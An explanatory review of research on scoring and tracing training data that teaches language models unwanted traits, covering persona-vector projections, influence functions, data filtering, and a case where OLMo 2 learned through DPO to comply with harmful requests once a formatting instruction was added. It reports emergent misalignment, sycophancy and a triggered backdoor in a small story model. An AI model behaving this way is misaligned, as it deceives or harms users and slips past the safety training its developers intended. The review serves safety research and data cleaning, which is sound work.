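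Vetter and colleagues answer the criticism of the judge by citing a study by Afonin and colleagues, which used the same kind of test and also had two people label answers. The judge's verdicts on whether an answer was misaligned matched theirs 91% and 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.75. A newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did better in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, with a kappa of 0.87 on 320 answers. It caught 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others.

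Judges agree less well on exact scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini gave the lowest or highest score to 81% of answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%. Their rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.60.

These figures resolve the concern that the judge rates answers as malicious when people wouldn't, but not the concerns about the small set of questions or the arbitrary cut-off. Those problems matter less within one study, where no plausible change of rule would eliminate the gap between Gemma 2's best features and random ones. The difference between selected and random documents is less secure. For Gemma 3, it is based on 25 misaligned answers out of 240 against 19 out of 480, so a few borderline scores could matter.

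## Scoring fine-tuning examples by projecting them onto a trait direction

Vetter and colleagues ranked web pages by how strongly they activated a feature. A fine-tuning example allows a more informative comparison, because it includes a prompt that the model can answer itself. If the model already flatters its users, one more flattering response will teach it little. The 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors therefore proposed scoring each example by how much further its response projects onto a trait direction than the model's own answer does. This score is the projection difference. A cheaper score, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer:

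projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the training response, y′ the model's own response and v a persona vector of length one. The activation a is usually the average over the response's tokens at one layer. Both scores use the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can compute them without a training run.

Suppose the trait direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), the training response has activation (2, 1), and the model's own response has activation (1, 0.5). The filter score is the training response's projection onto v, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The model's own response projects to 1.0, so the projection difference is 1.0. If the model's own response also had activation (2, 1), the filter score would still be 2.0, but the difference would be 0.

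The two scores can also rank examples differently. If a second response projects to 1.5 and the model's own answer to the same prompt projects to 0, the second response scores lower than the first example on the filter (1.5 against 2.0) but higher on the difference (1.5 against 1.0). The same subtraction works for preference pairs, with the rejected response replacing the model's own.

### Influence functions

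Neither score takes account of how training changes the weights. Influence functions, a method of training-data attribution borrowed from statistics, start from exactly that. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Give one example z a little extra weight ε and minimise again:

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the new minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so

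dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For any behaviour φ that depends on the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence of z:

influence = dφ/dε = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In a model with a single weight, if φ rises by 2 per unit of the weight, the gradient of the loss on z is −3, and the curvature H is 6, then the influence is −2 × (−3) / 6 = 1. Doubling the curvature to 12 halves the influence to 0.5, because moving the weight from its trained value then raises the loss on the other examples more steeply.

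When φ measures a trait, a positive influence means z strengthens the trait. When φ is instead the loss on a harmful answer, a negative influence means z makes that answer more likely.

The derivation assumes a single minimum, which language models don't have, and H has a row and a column for every weight. Researchers therefore approximate H, often with EK-FAC, or leave it out and compare gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that TracIn adds up the dot products of training and test gradients over several checkpoints. LESS, a later version for instruction tuning, uses cosine similarity so that long answers don't dominate.

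### From influence to projection difference

Usually φ is the loss on one test answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this choice favours training examples that share words with the answer over examples that share its character. In their example, a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers then replaced φ with the projection of the answer's activation onto an "evil" persona vector, a method they call Concept Influence. With this change, the top groups were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is only one example, but it shows why they measure influence on a direction instead of on the loss.

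With φ = v · a(x_test), the influence of a training example z is

−∇(v · a(x_test)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues use a series of approximations to reduce this to a projection difference. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each activation entry with respect to each weight, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation.

1. Set the Hessian to the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient of the projection is J_testᵀ v and the gradient of the loss is J_trainᵀ g, which leaves −v · (J_test J_trainᵀ g).
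2. Set the Jacobian product J_test J_trainᵀ to the identity matrix as well, which leaves −v · g.
3. Replace −g with the activation difference a(x, y) − a(x, y′). The result is the projection difference.
4. Drop a(x, y′) to get the vector filter.

The published derivation makes two sign errors that cancel, so its final formula is right. It includes the minus sign in the general formula for influence but omits it from the definition of Concept Influence onwards. It later treats g as proportional to a(x, y) − a(x, y′), but g should have the opposite sign, because it points in the direction in which the loss rises and moving towards the training response should lower the loss. Anyone who coded the intermediate formulas as printed would get the ranking in reverse order.

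We can confirm this with the earlier numbers if we take the loss to be half the squared distance to the training activation. At (1, 0.5), with the target at (2, 1), g is (−1, −0.5), so v · g = −1.0 and −v · g = 1.0, which equals the projection difference. A language model's loss depends on token probabilities, not on a distance between activations, so for real models, replacing −v · g with the projection difference is only a plausible guess.

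Setting the Hessian to the identity may reduce accuracy only slightly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) ranked examples of bad advice with EK-FAC and with plain gradient similarity, and EK-FAC was only slightly better at finding the influential ones.

Approximating the Jacobian product is more likely to cause problems. The product describes how a weight change made for a training prompt affects the activations on a test prompt. Replacing it with the identity assumes that the change carries over fully and without distortion between any two prompts. This is close to assuming that fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, and projection difference should work best when that is true. It should work worse when the training data has little in common with the situations where the trait would appear.

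### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets, each with half good and half bad examples. The datasets contained medical advice, code, opinions on political questions, and solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K. In one of the maths problems, Natalia sells half as many clips in May as in April, and the bad solution doubles April's number instead of halving it.

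The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset with LoRA and ranked the examples by each method. They then retrained the models without either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples, and had a language model score the retrained models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy. If a ranking is good, removing the top examples lowers the score and removing the bottom ones raises it.

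For the evil trait in Qwen, all the methods could produce such changes, and Concept Influence did best on every dataset. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples often made the model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, the evil score was near 1 after training on the full dataset and around 10 after training on the selected examples, according to a summary of *Concept Influence* by the research organisation FAR.AI.

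Projection difference and the vector filter beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions. They did worse on the flawed maths, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the bad solutions. Projection difference could still work where the filter failed, but it was less reliable than the gradient methods. A breakdown in the Jacobian approximation would produce this pattern, since a maths problem about clips has little in common with a question that could elicit malice. The choice of direction may also have contributed, because a wrong multiplication isn't especially evil, and a vector for dishonesty or carelessness might have detected it more easily.

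Projections did better on sycophancy. In Qwen, projection difference and Concept Influence both beat influence functions on all four datasets, and projection difference was the best method for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5 before fine-tuning. In Llama, the methods that use a direction beat influence functions for both traits, and the vector filter predicted sycophancy well from opinions and medical advice. Insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so that dataset provides little evidence about how the methods rank.

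The methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Speed compared with influence functions | Requires a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast | no |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast | no |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | – | yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | about the same | yes |

Projection difference takes longer than the filter because the model has to generate its own answer to every prompt. The times for the two gradient methods exclude estimating the Hessian, which also takes a lot of memory, so the real gap in running time is larger. Both gradient methods also used test answers from the model after it had trained on the data. They can therefore be used to explain a bad result and clean the dataset before retraining, but not to predict problems before the first training run, as the projections can.

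Concept Influence can also use a direction that nobody has named. Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They then compared crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder, trained before and after this change, and picked out the new features. Ranking the training examples by their influence on these features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where random ranking would give 0.5. The method therefore found backdoor examples without being given the trigger, as the spectral method did in 2018, but the model had only 33 million parameters and half of the dataset was poisoned.

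### Does the ranking do more than tell good data from bad?

When half a dataset is bad, a method can succeed just by separating the bad examples from the good ones, and a classifier that reads the text might do that too. Kowal and colleagues compared their four methods only with one another, so their results don't show how a projection compares with an LLM judge.

Paulo and colleagues ran a harder test, though with influence functions and not projections. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of them bad, and 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Then they removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

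| Removed fifth of the data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that labels text as safe or harmful. It correctly labelled all the examples as harmful, so the researchers ranked them by its confidence, although it was not designed to give precise confidence scores. Influence functions captured differences between bad examples that the classifier largely missed. The researchers confirmed this by training separately on each tenth of the influence ranking. Compared with random examples, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about as much.

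When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, much of this advantage disappeared. Filtering with WildGuard, a safety classifier, changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with influence functions. WildGuard also separated bad advice from good almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. Success on the half-bad medical data is therefore weaker evidence for projections than it seems. This applies less to flawed maths and insecure code, which a safety classifier might well not flag.

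The rankings partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of it. Rankings also worked best on the model that produced them. Across ten other Qwen and Llama models, the results were broadly consistent about which data was harmful but not about which examples had the most influence. A developer who scores data with a small model may therefore pick the wrong examples for a large one.

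### Choosing the safest 5% of real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a public collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations written by people. About 2 to 3% of its content is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base, a model without chat training, on the English part, and measured its ability to follow instructions over several turns with a benchmark called MTBench:

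| Training data | MTBench score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | about 0.5 |
| All the English conversations | 67 | about 2.3 |
| The safest 5% according to the vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The vector filter needed the least compute and gave the best result, matching the full dataset's benefit with a twentieth of the data. It may have had an advantage here because a model without chat training doesn't yet write answers that are useful for comparison.

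However, any small sample may be enough to teach a model to hold a conversation. Evil scores rose with the amount of data, so training on less would probably have kept them low even without the ranking. The ranking's contribution is the gain over training on a random 5%. All three evil scores are also close to the bottom of a 100-point scale.

### A ranking without a cut-off

Screening data before training requires a cutoff score. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) examined whether persona vectors could provide one. The researchers collected wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. One answer at the lowest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The answers aren't harmful content, but training on them can cause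 emergent misalignment. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the least wrong maths answers and over 60% of the time after training on the most wrong.

The researchers ran all 20 datasets through an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B and averaged each dataset's projections onto eight persona vectors. Within each subject, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism all rose as the answers became more wrong, with a median rank correlation of 0.80 for dishonesty. The starting levels differed so much between subjects that even the most absurd sports answers stayed below the overall average for dishonesty. Across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty projection had a correlation of only 0.05 with misalignment after training.

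Overconfidence and machiavellianism did better, at 0.55 and 0.78, but a developer would have needed to know in advance which trait to rely on. The test also used plain average projections, as the vector filter does. Subtracting the projections of the model's own answers might remove some of the difference between subjects, because the training response and the model's own answer to a cooking question are both about cooking.

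A second experiment did subtract a matched control, and the projections still did not predict how much harm the data would do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false claim at a time, for example that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. They generated the training answers with two kinds of system prompt, which they deleted before training. One told the model to answer as if the claim were true and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the claim was true. For 11 of 12 claims, answers from the first prompt made the model more misaligned.

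They then projected both sets of answers for seven of the facts and subtracted the projection of true answers written in the same way. Both sets scored higher than the true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts. The persona vectors therefore distinguished false answers from true ones, but didn't show which false version would cause more misalignment. Screening the text for harmful content was even less informative. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of any false dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%.

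Misalignment correlated with how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training. Among models trained with the first prompt's answers, the correlation was 0.96 on the standard misalignment questions, with one exception, a fact about Pluto. This measurement requires a trained model, so it can't be used to predict misalignment before training.

One trait, sycophancy, did separate the two versions on every fact, with the more damaging answers projecting 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations higher. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues don't count this as a success because their first prompt had ordered the model to assert a claim without qualification. The higher projections may therefore reflect the compliant tone of the answers rather than whatever caused the misalignment.

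### Whether a sycophancy direction captures sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) separates two of them, agreeing with a false claim although the model can give the correct answer, and praising the user. It also studies genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5", the reply contains both kinds of sycophancy.

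Researchers computed difference-of-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B. In the early layers, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering with any one of the three directions changed its own behaviour strongly and the others little, and the same pattern held in other models. The examples were mostly simple sums and facts, which made the behaviours easy to separate, though the results also held on two less artificial benchmarks.

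The score therefore depends heavily on the layer the direction comes from. A direction from an early layer could give a high sycophancy score to responses that agree with users who are right. The score also depends on the examples used to extract the direction. Suppose flattery and false agreement are perpendicular and a persona vector gives them equal weight. A response that lies 10 units along either one scores 7.1, so you can't tell from the score which behaviour the data would teach. A vector extracted mainly from flattery would give false agreement a very low score.

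Extraction prompts leave out parts of the concept. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues classified the text behind their own sycophancy vectors, they found plenty of some forms of sycophancy but little emotional validation, partly because of the situations their prompts described. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters associated obsequiousness with negative impressions and excitement with positive ones, so a developer might want to filter out obsequiousness and keep excitement. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found no single crosscoder feature with a cosine similarity above 0.38 to the sycophancy vector, which also suggests that the vector is a mixture.

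A sycophancy vector may also capture related traits, such as agreeableness. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave models 275 personas, measured each persona's agreeableness with a 40-item questionnaire, and found a correlation of up to 0.87 between agreeableness and sycophancy. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors may also be partly entangled with refusal.

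*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a model's sycophancy by steering with a vector is weak evidence that the vector represents sycophancy, although researchers usually defend trait directions this way. The paper compares a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers with existing vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had extracted without sycophancy labels. The test measured how strongly a model preferred answers that matched the user's stated opinion on philosophical questions.

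On average, the role vectors had 68% of the purpose-built vector's steering effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, but their absolute cosine similarity with it was always below 0.17. So vectors with similar steering effects don't necessarily give a dataset similar scores, as was also the case for the evil vectors extracted from different kinds of text.

In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, so some of the steering effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The evidence is stronger in Gemma, where the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. Kelkar and colleagues did not test a persona vector made by the standard procedure, which might behave differently from their purpose-built one.

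Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, used the standard procedure on a task where sycophancy has consequences. They gave OLMo 3 7B descriptions of personal problems and checked whether it challenged the writer when warranted, without contempt. Without steering, it did so 16% of the time. Steering against the sycophancy vector raised this to 20%, while steering towards a direction for constructive pushback raised it to 39%. The comparison is biased towards the second direction, because the researchers derived it from the replies of models already trained to give better advice and tested it partly on the same situations. Unwarranted pushback also rose, from 1% to 5%.

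Their other measurement, a projection difference averaged over a dataset, bears directly on data screening. They used the original model to process replies from a version trained to choose its approach more carefully, then compared the projections with those of the original's own replies to the same people. The trained version challenged people on 43% of the occasions that warranted it, yet its replies differed from the original's by only 0.02 standard deviations on the sycophancy direction. After further training with feedback on quality, the model also became less likely to accept a user's framing, with its score on a sycophancy benchmark falling from 4.68 to 3.92 out of 5, but its projection stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the original's.

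Replies that comforted people while encouraging unrealistic beliefs, or without respecting their ability to decide for themselves, projected higher on the direction than the average human reply. But the direction was barely better than chance at detecting whether a reply pushed back, with an AUROC of 0.57. A vector for impoliteness, made in the same way, separated contemptuous replies from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. The same procedure can produce a very good detector for one trait and a poor one for another. A developer can find out which by scoring a labelled sample of the behaviour before screening a whole dataset.

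## Tracing a harmful behaviour to OLMo 2's preference data

Kowal and colleagues knew which half of each dataset was bad because they had built the datasets that way. Developers usually start with a finished model that misbehaves, and any of several hundred thousand training examples could be responsible. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a behaviour of this kind in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The model was OLMo 2, from the research institute Ai2. The behaviour arose unintentionally during Ai2's preference training, and Ai2 had published the preference data and the versions of the model from before and after that stage.

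### What changed during DPO

After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused these requests when they appeared alone, but it often complied if the user added a harmless instruction about the length, tone or format of the answer.

Xiao and Aranguri measured this with 120 such prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used GPT-5-mini to score how harmful they were. For one prompt, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% before DPO to 95% after, though they presumably chose that prompt as a clear example. The effect also appeared with a separate set of more natural prompts, and it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

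The change barely showed up in Ai2's own safety tests. In the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7B model's average safety score falls from 94.6 to 93.7 during DPO, while its average across all benchmarks rises from 51.4 to 55.9.

The way Ai2 made the preference pairs may explain the behaviour. Twenty language models generated the responses, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but not for harmlessness. Ai2 used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. Suppose a response that complies with a harmful request gets 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following and 4 for honesty and truthfulness, while a refusal gets 1 for helpfulness and instruction-following and 5 for honesty and truthfulness. The compliant response averages 4.5 and the refusal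 3, so DPO would train the model to comply.

Ai2 adapted this procedure from the *Tulu 3* recipe (2024), whose preference data included about 65,500 prompts made by adding constraints to ordinary instructions. If OLMo 2's data had many similar prompts, refusals would also have scored lower for ignoring the constraint. That would help explain why a formatting instruction triggers the behaviour, but it is a guess about where the labels came from.

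### Matching the behaviour to preference pairs

A persona vector starts from a named trait. Xiao and Aranguri instead built a direction from the behaviour itself, by comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompt. As before, a(x, y) is the average activation over a response, here always computed with the SFT model. They defined two vectors:

behaviour difference vector: b = a(x, y_DPO) − a(x, y_SFT)

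datapoint difference vector: d = a(x, y_chosen) − a(x, y_rejected)

In the first, x is a test prompt, and y_DPO and y_SFT are the answers from after and before DPO. In the second, x is a training prompt with its chosen and rejected responses. Averaging b over 150 test prompts gives a single direction v, and each training pair gets a score:

score = cosine(d, v) = (d · v) / (‖d‖ ‖v‖)

The score is high when the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's answers changed during DPO. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign. (The researchers call v a probe, but it is an average difference, not a trained classifier.)

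Cosine similarity ignores the length of d, so it can rank pairs differently from a projection. If v = (0.6, 0.8), a pair with d = (1.2, 1.6) has a cosine of 1 and a projection of 2, while a pair with d = (10, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and a projection of 6. The first pair ranks higher by cosine because its two responses differ only in the behaviour, while the second ranks higher by projection because its responses differ more overall, even though much of that difference is unrelated to the behaviour.

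Finding the 150 prompts took a lot of computation. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and the researchers added one to three formatting instructions to each from a pool of 12. They sampled 100 answers from both versions of the model, with and without the instructions. They kept a prompt only if the DPO model gave harmful answers when the instructions were present and the other three combinations of model and prompt gave none. Fewer than 2% of the prompts passed.

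To check the direction, they added it to the SFT model's activations at layer 20. The model began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but its answers to the same requests without the instruction hardly changed. As in the risky-choice experiment by Wang, Engels and colleagues, adding one constant vector was enough to produce a behaviour that depends on a trigger. They chose layer 20 after testing layers 16 to 26 on the same 120 prompts they later used to evaluate retraining. Those prompts were therefore not fully held out, though choosing among 11 layers probably gave only a small advantage.

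The pairs at the top of the ranking looked like plausible causes. In most of them, the prompt was harmful and often gave detailed instructions about tone and format, the chosen response complied, and the rejected response refused. The five highest, with scores of 0.57 to 0.59, asked for crude, sexual or mocking material about real people or fictional characters. In the five lowest, the chosen response refused and the rejected response complied. One of these prompts asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, a harmless request. The direction therefore seems to partly measure whether a response complies or refuses, whatever the request.

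### Retraining on edited data

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the behaviour. To find out whether the pairs had caused it, Xiao and Aranguri edited the dataset and repeated DPO from the SFT model. These were the results, compared with a model they retrained on the unedited data:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on general performance |
|---|---|---|
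| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | maths and instruction-following about the same |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | slightly worse at maths |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | no significant change in maths |

(The OLMo 2 report gives 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B model, so the experiment may have used the larger model's data. The comparison would still be fair, because the baseline used the same data.)

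According to the appendix, removal and swapping also made the model slightly more likely to refuse safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, although the main text says removal did no harm on this test. A small increase in refusals would make sense if some of the 30,000 pairs had been teaching the model to answer harmless requests.

Swapping pairs has a stronger effect than removing them because it trains the model towards refusal on those prompts instead of leaving them out of training. Xiao and Aranguri take the 78% as a sign that the data contains systematically mislabelled pairs. The number alone is weak evidence for that, since reversing any pair in which one response complies and the other refuses would push the model in the same direction. The content of the top pairs is better evidence, but their labels are wrong by a standard of safety that GPT-4o was not asked to apply. Some of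 the 30,000 pairs probably have nothing to do with harm, and swapping those would train the model to prefer the worse answer. This could be why maths scores fell further as the number of swapped pairs grew.

To find the source models, the researchers calculated what percentage of each model's chosen responses were in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest percentages. They did this with four rankings, two based on activations and two on a language model's judgments, and each ranking gave a different set of four models.

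The 84% is for the most effective of the four sets, which came from a ranking that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. A pair can therefore score high by closely matching one instance of the behaviour. Because the researchers compared the sets on the behaviour itself, the best result probably overstates the effect a little. Dropping four models also removes far more data than dropping 30,000 pairs (about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models contributed equally, compared with 8%). The 84% is therefore poor evidence that filtering by source is more precise than filtering by pair. Filtering by source may still be practical for a developer with data to spare, because it doesn't require a cut-off score for individual pairs.

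Refusal may be unusually easy to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried a related method on OLMo 3 and found that filtering mostly did no better than removing random examples, except for refusal. Some behaviours may not come from suspicious-looking pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and argues that preference training can pass on this trait through neutral data.

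### Comparison with a judge and with gradients

Xiao and Aranguri compared their direction with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of the chosen and rejected responses from 0 to 100, and the difference was the pair's score. For the other, they adapted LESS, the gradient method, to DPO. They trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the data and looked for pairs whose gradients aligned with those of 150 examples of the harmful behaviour.

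With 30,000 pairs removed or swapped, the direction reduced harmful answers the most of the three methods, but both alternatives did better with the smallest removal, 3,000 pairs. One possible reason is that the top of the direction's ranking was full of crude comedy, while many of the harmful requests in the test were of other kinds. A developer who can remove only a few examples might prefer one of the alternatives.

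Chance may also explain some of the differences. Paulo and colleagues repeated each of their filtering tests to allow for this, but Xiao and Aranguri don't mention repeated runs, so small gaps between the methods are weak evidence that one works better than another.

A second version of the judge's instructions also asked it to consider whether the response followed the user's formatting instructions, with several examples. This made no significant difference, so a lack of guidance about the trigger doesn't by itself explain why the judge did worse. The judge was a small model, though, and a stronger one might have ranked the pairs better.

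The direction was much cheaper to apply to the whole dataset:

| Method | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour direction | 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor | about $30 |
| Gradient method | 128 hours on an H100 | about $320 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | fees for the model | $500 |

The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the direction. For that, the researchers had to generate 3.2 million answers (four sets of 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts) and score them with GPT-5-mini. The judge scored about 756,000 responses for $500. At the same price per response, scoring 3.2 million would cost over $2,000, or somewhat less if the answers are short. The gradient method had the same additional cost because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't use them. The judge may therefore have been the cheapest method overall for a single search. The direction becomes economical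 if a developer can build it from fewer prompts or reuse it on other datasets.

The researchers also tested removal and swapping with other formatting instructions. For each prompt, they drew two instructions at random from a new pool. They saw the same general trends, but used only ten prompts.

### Looking for behaviours nobody specified

Ranking the pairs requires a known behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri also tried a version that doesn't:

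1. Take a random sample of ordinary prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and compute a behaviour difference vector for each one, without averaging them.
2. Take a random sample of training pairs and compute their datapoint difference vectors.
3. Fill a table with the cosine similarity between every prompt and every pair.
4. Reorder the rows and columns with Ward's method, which starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups.

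Prompts on which the model changed in similar ways end up next to each other, as do the training pairs that match those changes. A person can then read the prompts and pairs in each block to see what they have in common. One block reflected changes in formatting, and another reflected longer greetings.

Two blocks contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The training pairs rewarded compliance in the first block but refusal in the second, where the model therefore learned the opposite of what the pairs were meant to teach. A developer who read only the pairs in the second block would have expected DPO to make the model safer.

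The researchers do not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the behaviour they started with. Only some of the harmful prompts in these blocks included a formatting instruction, and nothing in the table identifies that instruction as the trigger. They suggest that automated tools for interpreting the clusters could identify such triggers. For now, the method can alert a developer that compliance with harmful requests has increased, but finding out when the model complies takes further testing.

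Like the ranking, clustering needs answers from the model after DPO. In the main experiment, the researchers had already noticed the behaviour on LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts, and they chose the 150 prompts because the trained model misbehaved on them. The method therefore diagnoses an existing model and doesn't forecast what a dataset will do. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) later attempted such a forecast before running DPO. A diagnosis can still help with the next model if its data has the same flaw. Ai2 (2026) describes pairs in OLMo 3's preference data that also favour complying with harmful requests over refusing them.

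## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

Unlike Xiao and Aranguri's diagnosis of OLMo 2, a forecast can use only the dataset and the model before training. Some forecasts only rank the expected changes in traits, some give the direction of each change, and some give its size. A developer who knows only that flattery ranks above humour still doesn't know whether the model will flatter people more than it did before.

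### Why a ranking of examples is not a forecast

Even a correct ranking of training examples by influence doesn't show what the whole dataset will teach. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a post on research by Xiaoqing Sun, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, gives the example of OLMo 3 7B, which began to validate a user's psychosis after DPO. The researchers scored the preference pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method. The highest-scoring pair favoured complying over refusing, which fits the change, but the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusing. The ranking doesn't explain why the model learned to comply when the dataset contained examples of both.

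When training examples are ranked by their influence on a behaviour, one always comes top, whatever the model learned. Suppose three training pairs push a model towards compliance by 5, −4 and −4 units. The first pair contributes most to compliance, but the total is −3, a push towards refusal. Deleting the first pair and retraining would confirm that it mattered, but the developer still wouldn't know the overall effect. Predicting that requires adding up the effects of all the examples, including those that push towards refusal.

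### Finding the concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses

Bhalla and colleagues made such a forecast for Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 built for OLMo 3. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's separate SFT data, then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. (The main text places the SAE at layer 24 and the appendix at layer 20.) Because an SAE often splits one concept over many features, they grouped features that tend to fire on the same text, which gave 814 clusters. They then looked for clusters that were more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones:

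1. For each pair, record how often each cluster's features fire in the two responses combined, ignoring which response was chosen. Sort the pairs into 512 groups with similar records.
2. For each pair and each cluster, count the features active only in the chosen response, subtract the number active only in the rejected response, and divide by the number of features in the cluster. Call the result u. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens.
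3. Compare the average u inside a group of pairs with the average u in all the other groups.
4. Repeat the comparison on each half of the data. Discard any difference that changes sign, and rank the rest by the smaller of the two.

The researchers ignored the labels in the first step. If they had grouped pairs by how the chosen response differs from the rejected one, the later test would only have rediscovered those differences.

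The third step uses Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups vary equally:

Δ = mean(u inside) − mean(u outside)

z = Δ / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

d = Δ / s_pooled

Here s is the standard deviation of u, and n is the number of pairs. The ratio z measures how clearly the difference stands out from chance, and d, known as Cohen's d, measures how large the difference is compared with the variation between pairs.

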